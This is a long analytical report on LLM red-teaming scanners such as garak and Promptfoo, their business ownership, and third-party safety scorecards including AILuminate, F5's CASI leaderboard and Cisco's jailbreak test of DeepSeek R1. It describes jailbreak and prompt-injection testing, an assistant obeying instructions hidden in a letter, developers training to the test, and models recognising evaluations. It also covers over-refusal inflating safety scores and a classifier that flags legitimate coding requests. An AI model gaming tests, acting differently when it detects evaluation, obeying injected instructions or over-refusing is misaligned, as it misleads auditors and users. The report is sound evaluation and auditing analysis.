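Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They also compiled their catalogue of 390 tools, in searches that ended in September 2023. They studied AI audits of every kind, not only those of language models.

The catalogue had plenty of tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, yet the auditors often adapted what they found or built their own to handle the tedious or difficult tasks in their particular audits. It had far fewer tools for other parts of the job, such as discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for changes. The auditors also had trouble finding tools, getting good data that nobody had tampered with, applying consistent standards and protecting the integrity of an audit.

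An outside auditor can use garak to send a bank's chatbot thousands of prompts. But even with more attacks added, garak can't collect customers' complaints, work out which of them have a common cause, or get the bank to hand over its filter logs. The auditor will probably write a few scripts for these jobs, but the scripts may be useless for the next audit because every bank stores its records differently.

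The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, starting with those who had carried out notable audits. These people are probably better at building tools than most developers, so the habit may be less common outside this group. Of the 27 interviews, 22 were in North America and five were in Europe.

Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the audit as a whole. A tool doesn't determine how to conduct an audit, so two auditors could run garak on the same chatbot and still disagree about which probes to include, how many failures are too many and who should see the results. The survey's examples of tools, such as AI Fairness 360, measure bias in automated decisions, so the 62% can't be used to estimate the share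 of auditors who use a language model scanner.

The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues are more recent and closer to today's scanners, but the interviewees make or use red-teaming datasets, so they also already work in the field. None of these samples includes developers who have never tested a chatbot against an attacker, and those developers matter most for estimating how far the tools have spread.

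### Four routes into use

Most developers probably start using these tools from the command line. NVIDIA distributes garak as a Python package, and developers can install Promptfoo through three common package managers or run it without installing it. A single employee can try either tool without asking for a budget.

Prompts can stay on the user's machine during a Promptfoo evaluation if the target model runs there too, but prompts to a commercial model have to go to its provider. Promptfoo's introduction says that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine and that prompts never leave it, yet the same page includes instructions to get an access key from a model provider. A bank that tests with real customer messages should therefore check where the target, the attacking model and the judge run.

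Software teams usually have a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, which builds and tests a program whenever someone changes it. According to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*, the pipeline can automatically run the tests in a Promptfoo configuration file, and the team can compare the results with those from an earlier version before releasing an update.

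Promptfoo can also review a proposed code change for security problems specific to language models. The review examines the code, not the model's responses, so finding no problems doesn't replace testing the application.

Pipelines normally start when the team changes something. In the smart-home example, the model's provider made the change, so nothing would have triggered the tests. A team that depends on someone else's model therefore needs scheduled runs as well. It also needs to control the version of the testing tool. A Russian guide, electrikman.ru's *Promptfoo*, recommends installing one fixed version for repeatable results.

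A container is a package that holds a program and the other software it needs. BlackIce, the toolkit from Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, puts several red-teaming tools into one container. This avoids the common problem of tools needing incompatible versions of the same library, and it lets a developer and an outside auditor run identical software. The container doesn't prevent changes to a commercial model that the tools access remotely.

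Red Hat's pipeline builds garak into a larger cloud platform, and OpenAI plans to do the same with Promptfoo in Frontier, its platform for building and running agents. This may be the easiest way for a large company to adopt the tools, since the tests, agents and records are in one place. The company running the platform also chooses the default attacks and detectors. If that company also developed the model, customers who accept the defaults are letting it choose the tests for its own model.

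### Why teams test less than they could

Hasan and colleagues call for research into the barriers to adopting newer test methods, so how much each barrier matters is still mostly guesswork, though some of the barriers follow from simple arithmetic.

A small suite might have 200 prompts and collect five responses to each. One run then needs 1,000 responses from the target and, with a judge model, another 1,000 verdicts. A team that runs the suite on 20 changes a day would make 40,000 model calls. An obvious compromise is to run a few dozen tests on every change and save the full scan for major releases. Cheaper judges would also help. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that has agreed to buy Fiddler AI, claims that Fiddler's purpose-built models reduce evaluation costs by up to 98% because they need no calls to outside models. That figure is a best case, and the saving is of little use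 if the cheaper models misjudge more responses.

Unstable results and false alarms are harder to fix with money. Suppose a chatbot is healthy, but each of 100 tests has a 0.5% chance of failing anyway, either because the output varies or because the detector makes a mistake. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

A pipeline that requires every test to pass will therefore block about 39% of harmless changes. Developers will soon learn to rerun the tests until they pass, and will then do the same when the failures are real.

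The team could relax the rule and block a change only if at least three tests fail. This would reduce false blocks to about 1.4%. But if a bad update raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 2%, the pipeline would block it only about 32% of the time. Running more tests would help but cost more. The team could also keep the strict rule for a few critical actions, such as sending money, where an ordinary program can check the outcome, so the judge's errors don't matter.

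Someone then has to take responsibility for fixing the failures a scan finds. If a bank's assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a letter, the team that wrote the system prompt could add a warning, the team that runs the email system could restrict who the assistant can email, and the model's developer could train the model to resist such instructions. Each can reasonably think that one of the others should fix the problem. The security staff who ran the scan may have no authority over any of them.

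Webster and D'Angelo write that security and safety testing was the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies. They were selling a remedy, so they had reason to emphasise the problem, but it is plausible that many teams first encounter these tests when a release is waiting for approval. A product team responsible for both the tests and the deadline can loosen the criteria. Ojewale and colleagues note that internal auditors have better access than outsiders, but that internal audits may also produce false assurance. A bank can reduce that risk by having the product team run the tests and the risk department set the threshold.

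### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Webster wrote Promptfoo as a side project while leading a language-model team at Discord, a messaging company. By March 2026, Promptfoo had 23 employees and had raised about $23 million from investors. On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire the company and integrate its technology into Frontier. The Next Web reported that the companies did not disclose the terms.

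Promptfoo compares OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, so users had reason to worry. The founders promised that the tool would remain open source and continue to support a diverse range of providers and models. In its own announcement, OpenAI committed the two companies to continue building the open-source project, but did not mention the licence or other companies' models. According to The Next Web, however, OpenAI pledged in a post on X that Promptfoo would stay open source under its current licence.

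| Subject | Promise in March 2026 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Open source, under the current licence | Promptfoo's code is still under the MIT licence |
| Other companies' models | Continued support for many providers | Updates have added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and improved support for models that users run themselves |
| Commercial product | Testing built into Frontier | OpenAI offers business customers a managed red-teaming service |

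So far the promises have held. According to AppSec Santa, Promptfoo added Claude Opus 4.7 in version 0.121.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three minor releases later. Electrikman.ru's guide describes version 0.123.1, which updated the connection to Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. This is reassuring, although adding a competitor's model to a list takes little work. Favouritism would be harder to spot if developers refined Promptfoo's attacks mainly on OpenAI's models or were slow to support a competitor's new features.

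Some buyers may leave Promptfoo without waiting for evidence of a problem. Sacra's investor research note, *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, argues that although the tool still works with many suppliers' models, companies that use several of them now have a reason to buy from a neutral vendor. The argument makes sense, especially since Promptfoo's repository lists Anthropic among its users, but it is a prediction and not a count of buyers who have left.

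The managed service also has narrower terms than the free program. OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells customers to submit only code or other assets they own or have express permission to test. They need OpenAI's written consent to look for vulnerabilities in open-source or third-party code. These rules are sensible for a service that could help criminals find weaknesses, but they would hamper a researcher who wanted to examine a widely used open-source agent without asking OpenAI first. The free program's MIT licence has no such condition, so outside testers have more to lose than the bank if the open-source version falls behind.

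Selling extra features on top of a free tool is called the "open core" business model. Giskard works this way too, and has put some of its newest attacks into its commercial Hub. Sales fund developers whose work also benefits users of the free version, but the company has a reason to keep the best features for paying customers. OpenAI presents its managed service as better suited to coordination, review and reporting than a program on one person's computer. Auditors lose little if the paid product differs only in those ways, but the free scan will gradually become a weaker test under the same name if new attacks or better detectors appear only in the paid product.

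### What a right to fork protects

Anyone can fork an open-source project, meaning copy the code and develop it independently, and this is the usual reply to worries about ownership. The MIT licence allows people to use, change and sell Promptfoo's code as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. OpenAI could publish future versions under different terms, but users could keep developing the last MIT version. This protects a bank from suddenly losing its test program, and lets an auditor keep an old version to repeat an old scan.

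The licence does not oblige anyone to continue the work. Promptfoo had about 2,200 forks in August 2026, according to Star History, but GitHub counts a fork whenever someone makes their own copy, often just to propose a change. One copy from that month still has Promptfoo's introduction, including the statement that the project is part of OpenAI. A successor would need people to add new attacks, repair broken connections to models and answer security reports. Star History counted 57 pushes, or batches of changes, to Promptfoo in a week, a pace that volunteers would find hard to match. A scanner that is not kept up to date gives reassuring results because it no longer tries the attacks that work.

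A fork also doesn't come with the original's name, its staff, or any service that runs on the company's servers. If a contract or an internal policy requires a Promptfoo scan, someone has to decide whether a scan with the renamed fork counts.

Fiddler Auditor shows that a tool can lose its maintainer without changing owners. By March 2025, its code had gone a year without an update. Its maker, Fiddler AI, found a buyer only in November 2026, when CrowdStrike signed agreements to acquire it and Dreadnode, the company behind the red-teaming agent that assembles its own tests (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026) reports that neither purchase had closed and that the *Wall Street Journal* put the price at about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million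 for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's technology as part of its security platform, under the name Falcon Observe.

### NVIDIA, Microsoft and the UK AI Security Institute

Large institutions maintain three of the other main tools, and each has different reasons to continue. garak was in a personal GitHub account in March 2024 and in NVIDIA's by May 2025. The licence was Apache 2.0 at both dates, so users lost nothing in the move, and the project gained a wealthy sponsor. NVIDIA develops language models and sells chips to other companies that build them, so it isn't disinterested, but it doesn't depend on selling garak. Trendshift counted 45 accepted code changes to garak in the 61 days to mid-November 2026.

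Microsoft's position is closer to OpenAI's, because it sells AI products that its own tool, PyRIT, can test. PyRIT came partly out of testing those products, so its methods have been used in practice, but Microsoft's needs may also determine which attacks get attention first. PyRIT has the same MIT licence as Promptfoo. Its releases in July and September 2026 suggest that Microsoft is still investing in it.

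The UK AI Security Institute, which maintains Inspect, sells neither models nor scanners, so Inspect has the least commercial conflict of interest. But it depends on public money and on what ministers want the institute to do. Its results can also still be biased, because a company can write tests that flatter its own models.

Other organisations that depend on a project may protect it better than its maintainer's good intentions do. Derczynski and colleagues report that many companies have built successful products on garak, and Red Hat's pipeline relies on it. COMPL-AI now runs on Inspect. If NVIDIA lost interest in garak, or the British government in Inspect, these users would have a reason to pay for a fork, and some of them already know the code.

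A developer can also prepare for a change of tool. The bank's own prompts, definitions of failure and archive of labelled responses took time to produce, and it can't download replacements. If the bank stores them in plain files outside any vendor's platform, it can run the same tests with a different scanner. It can also run both scanners side by side for a while to find out how much of the difference in results comes from the tool.

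## What third-party scorecards can and cannot show

A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model rarely sees all of the developer's test results. It can instead consult a third-party scorecard, a published rating of models by an organization that neither built nor deployed them. Most scorecards work like a scan, except that someone outside the bank chooses the prompts, the detectors and the scoring method.

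Other scorecards rate companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on their published documents and survey answers. Yet in November an xAI model came third on a leaderboard for resistance to attack. Both results can be right, because a company can train a model that resists jailbreaks and still have poor plans for serious risks. A bank may care about both jailbreak resistance and risk planning, but it has to know which one a grade describes.

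### How MLCommons grades a chatbot

MLCommons, an American non-profit, developed the AILuminate benchmark with support from the AI Verify Foundation, which makes Moonshot. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark works.

1. Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts, which cover 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. Some represent a user who asks outright, and others a user who tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.
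2. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random. Developers can practise on one set. The other is for official grades, and MLCommons keeps it secret.
3. The system answers each prompt, with no follow-up questions.
4. Several judge models decide whether each response violates a written standard, and a program combines their verdicts. MLCommons also keeps the choice of judges secret, because a developer who had them could use them as a filter and get a perfect score.
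5. MLCommons compares the share of violating responses with that of a reference system.

MLCommons bases the reference score on "accessible" models, which have open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse score. The table shows the grades and the English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The third column assumes a reference system with 120 violations in 12,000 responses.

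| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Number of violations | Systems with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses, whatever the reference | 0–12 | None |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | 13–60 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many | 61–179 | Eight, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B |
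| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 180–359 | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | 360 or more | OLMo 7B |

These models date from 2024, so the grades are of little use for choosing a model now. But they show that a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, could get a better grade than GPT-4o.

Ghosh and colleagues consider the judges' errors the largest source of uncertainty, and warn that the error band around a result can span several grades. They designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to many false alarms. They argue that these false alarms affect the grades much less than the scores, because the judges also raise them for the reference system.

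When judges flag acceptable responses, a scorecard can understate how much better one system is than another. Suppose the reference system actually violates the standard in 1% of its responses and a better system in 0.2%. The better system has a fifth as many violations and should be rated "Very Good". But if the judges also flag 2% of acceptable responses, the reported rates will be 2.98% and 2.20%. The ratio is then 0.74, so the better system is rated only "Good". Even a system with no violations would have a reported rate of 2%, which is too high for "Excellent".

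MLCommons also has a draft jailbreak benchmark, which tests models with and without attacks. The MLCommons white paper defines the "resilience gap" as the share of acceptable responses without an attack minus the share under attack. MLCommons reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as without one. In the text-only results, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives three systems a "Very Good" and none an "Excellent". It doesn't name the systems, so a buyer learns that jailbreaks are a general problem but not which model to avoid.

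### F5's monthly leaderboard

F5, an American application security company, publishes a monthly leaderboard of AI models' security. It took over the project when it bought the AI security firm CalypsoAI. According to F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard*, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) weights simple and complex attacks differently, so a model that fails under a simple attack should score worse than one that fails only under a complex one. F5 also scores models on their resistance to autonomous attacking agents and ranks them separately on that score. It tests popular models and those that its customers use.

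The table shows the top ten in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* in late November 2026. "Performance" is an average of ordinary capability benchmarks.

| Rank | Model | CASI (out of 100) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.00 | 23.2% |
| 2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.61 | 43.4% |
| 3 | Grok 4.7 High | 93.31 | 46.4% |
| 4 | GPT-5.4 | 93.21 | 18.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 93.05 | 50.8% |
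| 6 | Qwen 3.8-Max | 92.31 | 40.2% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort | 92.30 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 5.5 Reasoning | 92.00 | 57.6% |
| 9 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.78 | 56.0% |
| 10 | GPT-6 Luna | 89.15 | 38.1% |

A CASI of 93 does not mean the model stops 93% of attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 92.54 in July 2026, but in the same month F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) reported that a jailbreak from outside researchers had succeeded against it 35% of the time, the lowest rate among 26 models.

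Fewer than three points separate second place from ninth, which means little when scores on the leaderboard can move much further in a month. The table below shows how four models' scores changed, using past results archived in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026).

| Model | May 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
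| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |

All four models, from three companies, scored lower in June and had mostly or fully recovered by August, probably because the test changed rather than the models. In its commentary for June, however, F5 described Anthropic's models as having "softened" and the Qwen family as having declined. F5 regularly adds new attacks to the test. In August 2025, a set of 10,000 prompts written entirely by AI agents cut the average score by 12.5%. A bank that required a CASI of at least 85 would have accepted Qwen3.5 in May, rejected it in June and accepted it again in August.

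### Fifty prompts and a headline

In early 2025, Cisco reported that DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese reasoning model, had failed to block any of the harmful prompts in a test. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had drawn 50 prompts at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public test set. They ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each, with R1's temperature at zero, and used software and people to check the responses. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 prompts, and the whole test cost less than $50.

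Fifty successes in 50 attempts is strong evidence of a high attack success rate, even though the sample is small. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in a row is p⁵⁰. That chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 92.9%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 100%. The interval applies to HarmBench-style prompts under Cisco's attack. It doesn't measure how R1 would handle instructions hidden in a bank customer's letter, or how a product that puts a filter in front of R1 would perform.

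The press also compared R1 with other models in the test. Capacity reported that attacks succeeded 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both too far below R1's 100% to be chance. Futurism gave Meta's Llama 3.1 a rate of 96%. If Llama also faced 50 prompts, it blocked two more than R1, which could easily be luck. "Two well-known open models fail nearly every test" would have been a better summary than "DeepSeek fails every test", though the latter was accurate.

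Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. The test couldn't show this because it didn't compare R1 with a version trained differently. Llama 3.1 did almost as badly even though it isn't a reasoning model, which weakens Cisco's explanation. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into safety training.

By August 2025, an updated R1 ranked eighth on F5's leaderboard, with a CASI of 58.77. A reader would have thought R1 defenceless from Cisco's result alone, but might have thought it fairly secure from F5's. The results don't conflict, because the model version, attacks and scoring all differed. Neither gives a failure rate that a buyer could expect in use.

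### The tested model and the product

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report on 15 commercial models, states that it measured base models, without the system prompts and filters of a deployed product. Those additions can matter as much as the choice of model. In the AILuminate results, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large each rose from "Fair" to "Good" when MLCommons tested them with output moderation.

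A filter can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against one model and 2% against another. If the first has a filter that stops nine out of ten harmful responses, only 1% of attacks on it succeed, which makes it the safer choice.

Settings also affect the results. Conley and Chang tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its reasoning mode. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 44.83 percentage points less often with reasoning on. A customer of a product built on Grok would probably not know which mode the product used.

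Scores for base models are worth publishing because every product built on a weak model inherits the weakness and needs stronger protection around it. However, MLCommons does not let a developer advertise a grade for a system whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from those in the test. The developer must present even a previously tested model as untested if it has a new system prompt. Under that rule, almost every chatbot that a bank builds on a graded model counts as untested.

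A model's score also depends on whether the attacks are single prompts or conversations. Conley and Chang ran about 2,000 single prompts against each model, and about 7,000 attacks in conversations across all 15 models combined. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with single prompts and 11.16% in conversations. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%, and for Gemini 3 Pro 18.10% and 73.35%. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations. A scorecard based on single prompts, such as AILuminate, would rank these models differently from one based on conversations.

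Each model had only about 97 conversations, with nearly five attacks in each on average, so the conversation figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The direction is still clear for models with large gaps. Writing for MLCommons, Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapts to the target would succeed much more often. In an exploratory study for them, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement.

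### After the test

The change to Claude Fable 5 after its release was unusually public. F5 reports that the American government suspended access to the model in June 2026 over a jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that sends requests for finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users still selected "Claude Fable 5", but tests of such requests run before the suspension no longer described the responses they would get.

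A rating of one model is also poor evidence about its successor. F5's scores for xAI's models show how far they can swing.

| Date of the leaderboard or report | Model | CASI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 3.32 |
| October 2025 | Grok 4 | 76.06 |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 89.61 |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 16.25 |
| November 2026 | Grok 4.7 High | 93.31 |

Changes in F5's attacks can't explain the first jump, because Claude Sonnet 4's score changed by no more than a point over the same two months. Frequent retesting is the obvious remedy, which gives monthly leaderboards an advantage over a paper published once. But a new score is only useful to buyers if it comes out before they switch to the new model.

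### Training for the test

In July 2025, F5 noticed that Crescendo, an attack Microsoft had published the year before, was becoming less effective, while two of F5's unpublished attacks still succeeded often. F5 concluded that developers might be "teaching to the test". This is plausible, but F5's attacks may just be better than Crescendo, and F5 has a commercial interest in attacks that only it can run. Some developers don't even fix known weaknesses. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

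MLCommons protects AILuminate by keeping the official prompts secret and holding others in reserve in case a developer's results look suspicious. It also forbids developers to tune a model to refuse the benchmark's topics, and can permanently ban a system for breaking the rules. Because the official prompts are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. They can only look at the practice set, most of which MLCommons releases on request.

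Even when a test's prompts are secret, a developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same for any leaderboard that lets developers withdraw results. The remedy is to register every version before the test and publish all the scores.

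A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. These scores don't show that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Recognition may hardly matter for a blunt request such as how to build a bomb, since a model should refuse either way. The risk is greater with agents, whose test environments can look artificial. A buyer can reduce this risk by building tests from real customer messages and running them in a copy of the real application.

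### What outsiders can't see

F5 couldn't tell why Grok 4.20 did so much better than earlier Grok models. It said the model's behaviour might have changed permanently, or xAI might only have rewritten a system prompt and could change it again. An outsider who can only send prompts and read responses can't determine which explanation is right.

Ojewale and colleagues write that such limited access leaves external auditors without the information they need for a legitimate independent assessment. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need the model's weights, which allow stronger attacks and closer study, and documents about its training and deployment. When auditors have only the model's responses, a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because any jailbreak they find is a real weakness, but someone with the weights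 might quickly find one they missed.

Developers can fairly refuse to give auditors full access, because anyone who got hold of leaked weights could remove the model's safeguards. They could instead let auditors work on site, or give them the system prompt and a description of the filters. A bank could use those two documents to answer many of the questions that a score leaves open.

### Does the score measure safety?

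Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. Many tests of language models have weak construct validity. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. In a 2025 survey of 210 safety benchmarks, cited by Conley and Chang, Becker and colleagues found that the benchmarks often measure a substitute for safety.

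When AILuminate grades a model by hazard, it counts each violating response under the category of its prompt, on the assumption that the two match. If a prompt about defamation produces a response that helps with fraud, the failure counts under defamation. The overall grade is unaffected, but a bank that looked up the grade for non-violent crime, which includes fraud, would miss the failure.

F5 offers some evidence that its score is valid. The models at the top of its leaderboard also best resisted a jailbreak, which succeeded 35% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. Agreement between separate tests is the right kind of evidence, but this comparison is partly circular because F5 had added the same jailbreak to its own test that month. Haiku, however, already led the leaderboard in May.

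A safety score may also mostly reflect general capability. A developer can then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing" in 2024. According to Conley and Chang's summary, scores for truthfulness and for resistance to fixed attacks closely tracked capability, but scores for resistance to adaptive attacks did not.

F5's newer results show that capability and security don't always rise together. In July 2026, the latest flagship models had similar performance, between about 38% and 53%, but their CASI scores ranged from 16.25 to 93.08. More capability can also make a model easier to attack, as it did with instructions hidden in text encodings. In September 2025, the smallest GPT-5 model scored 86.44, the middle one 84.14 and the largest 82.34. A bank that replaced the smallest model with a more capable one could become more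 vulnerable without noticing.

Over-refusal can also raise a safety score. On AILuminate, a model that refused every prompt would have no violations and would be rated "Excellent" if the judges made no mistakes. MLCommons' rule against refusing whole topics discourages this, but even a targeted safeguard can refuse too much. Anthropic says the classifier it added to Claude Fable 5 blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests.

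F5 prints performance next to security, which helps, since a model that refused everything would have a performance of zero. It also publishes a "risk-to-performance ratio". Despite the name, all ten values in the November table fit a weighted average:

0.6 × CASI / 100 + 0.4 × performance

Claude Sonnet 5 ranks first for security but ninth on the combined score, where Claude Opus 5.5 Reasoning ranks first. A model that refused every request would score 0.60 if its CASI were 100, only slightly below the 0.63 that GPT-5.4, a working model, gets. The separate columns are therefore more informative than the combined score, but neither measures how often a model refuses harmless questions from customers.

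### Who pays for the rating

F5 sells AI Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs, and AI Red Team, which attacks a customer's system to test it. In an announcement in CXO Insight ME, F5 presents the leaderboards as a complement to these products. In its post on R1, Cisco recommended that companies use third-party guardrails and mentioned its own product, AI Defense. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Conley and Chang's conclusion that the security perimeter "has to move outside the model". Cisco sells protection that works there.

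The advice may still be right, since filters do stop some attacks and a company that defends AI systems knows a lot about how they fail. But a rater that sells a remedy gains from alarming results, and is unlikely to recommend a free fix, such as taking away an agent's permission to send email. R1's result also got more attention than Llama's, though the two results were nearly the same.

MLCommons has the opposite conflict of interest, because some of the companies it grades help to run it. Its board includes large companies, and the paper on its AILuminate benchmark has authors from Google, Meta and NVIDIA. Sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. The benchmark uses several judge models, partly to avoid favouring any one developer, and an open working group agreed on the hazards. These protections are sensible, but MLCommons depends on its members' money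 and cooperation, so it has less reason than F5 to publish embarrassing results.

Buyers can compare scorecards from raters with different interests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost is more useful than an index score because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. Whether a test can be reproduced matters more than the rater's motive. Anyone with the prompts, the attack code and $50 could have repeated Cisco's test of R1, but Cisco's post named the test set without listing the 50 prompts or providing the code.

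### Decisions that a scorecard can inform

| Decision | What a scorecard adds | What the buyer has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to shortlist | A reason to drop models far below the rest | Whether the others can do the job |
| Which of two close models to choose | Almost nothing | Both models in the same application, with the same prompts |
| Whether the model needs a filter | Evidence of how easily the bare model gives in | Attacks and harmless requests, with the filter on |
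| Whether to accept a new version | A warning if the new version did worse | Saved tests, before the switch |
| Whether to release the application | Background only | The whole application, with its documents, tools and permissions |

Large gaps that appear on several scorecards are the most reliable guide for shortlisting models. In July 2026, a bank could reasonably have preferred a model with a CASI score of 93 to one with a score of 16, but not one with 93.31 to one with 93.21. It could not have predicted from these scores how its own chatbot would behave.

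New versions need particular care because they can score lower than their predecessors. In May 2025, F5 noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 88, compared with 94 for its predecessor, and that GPT-4.1 had scored 51, compared with 67 for GPT-4o. Later models from both companies did much better, so updates don't consistently make a model safer or less safe.

A buyer's own tests need not be expensive. Cisco's test of R1 cost at most a dollar per prompt. At that rate, a bank could run 300 hostile prompts against each of three shortlisted models for at most $900, using its own system prompt and filters. Labelling the responses and writing harmless requests to check for over-refusal would probably cost more, because people have to do much of that work.
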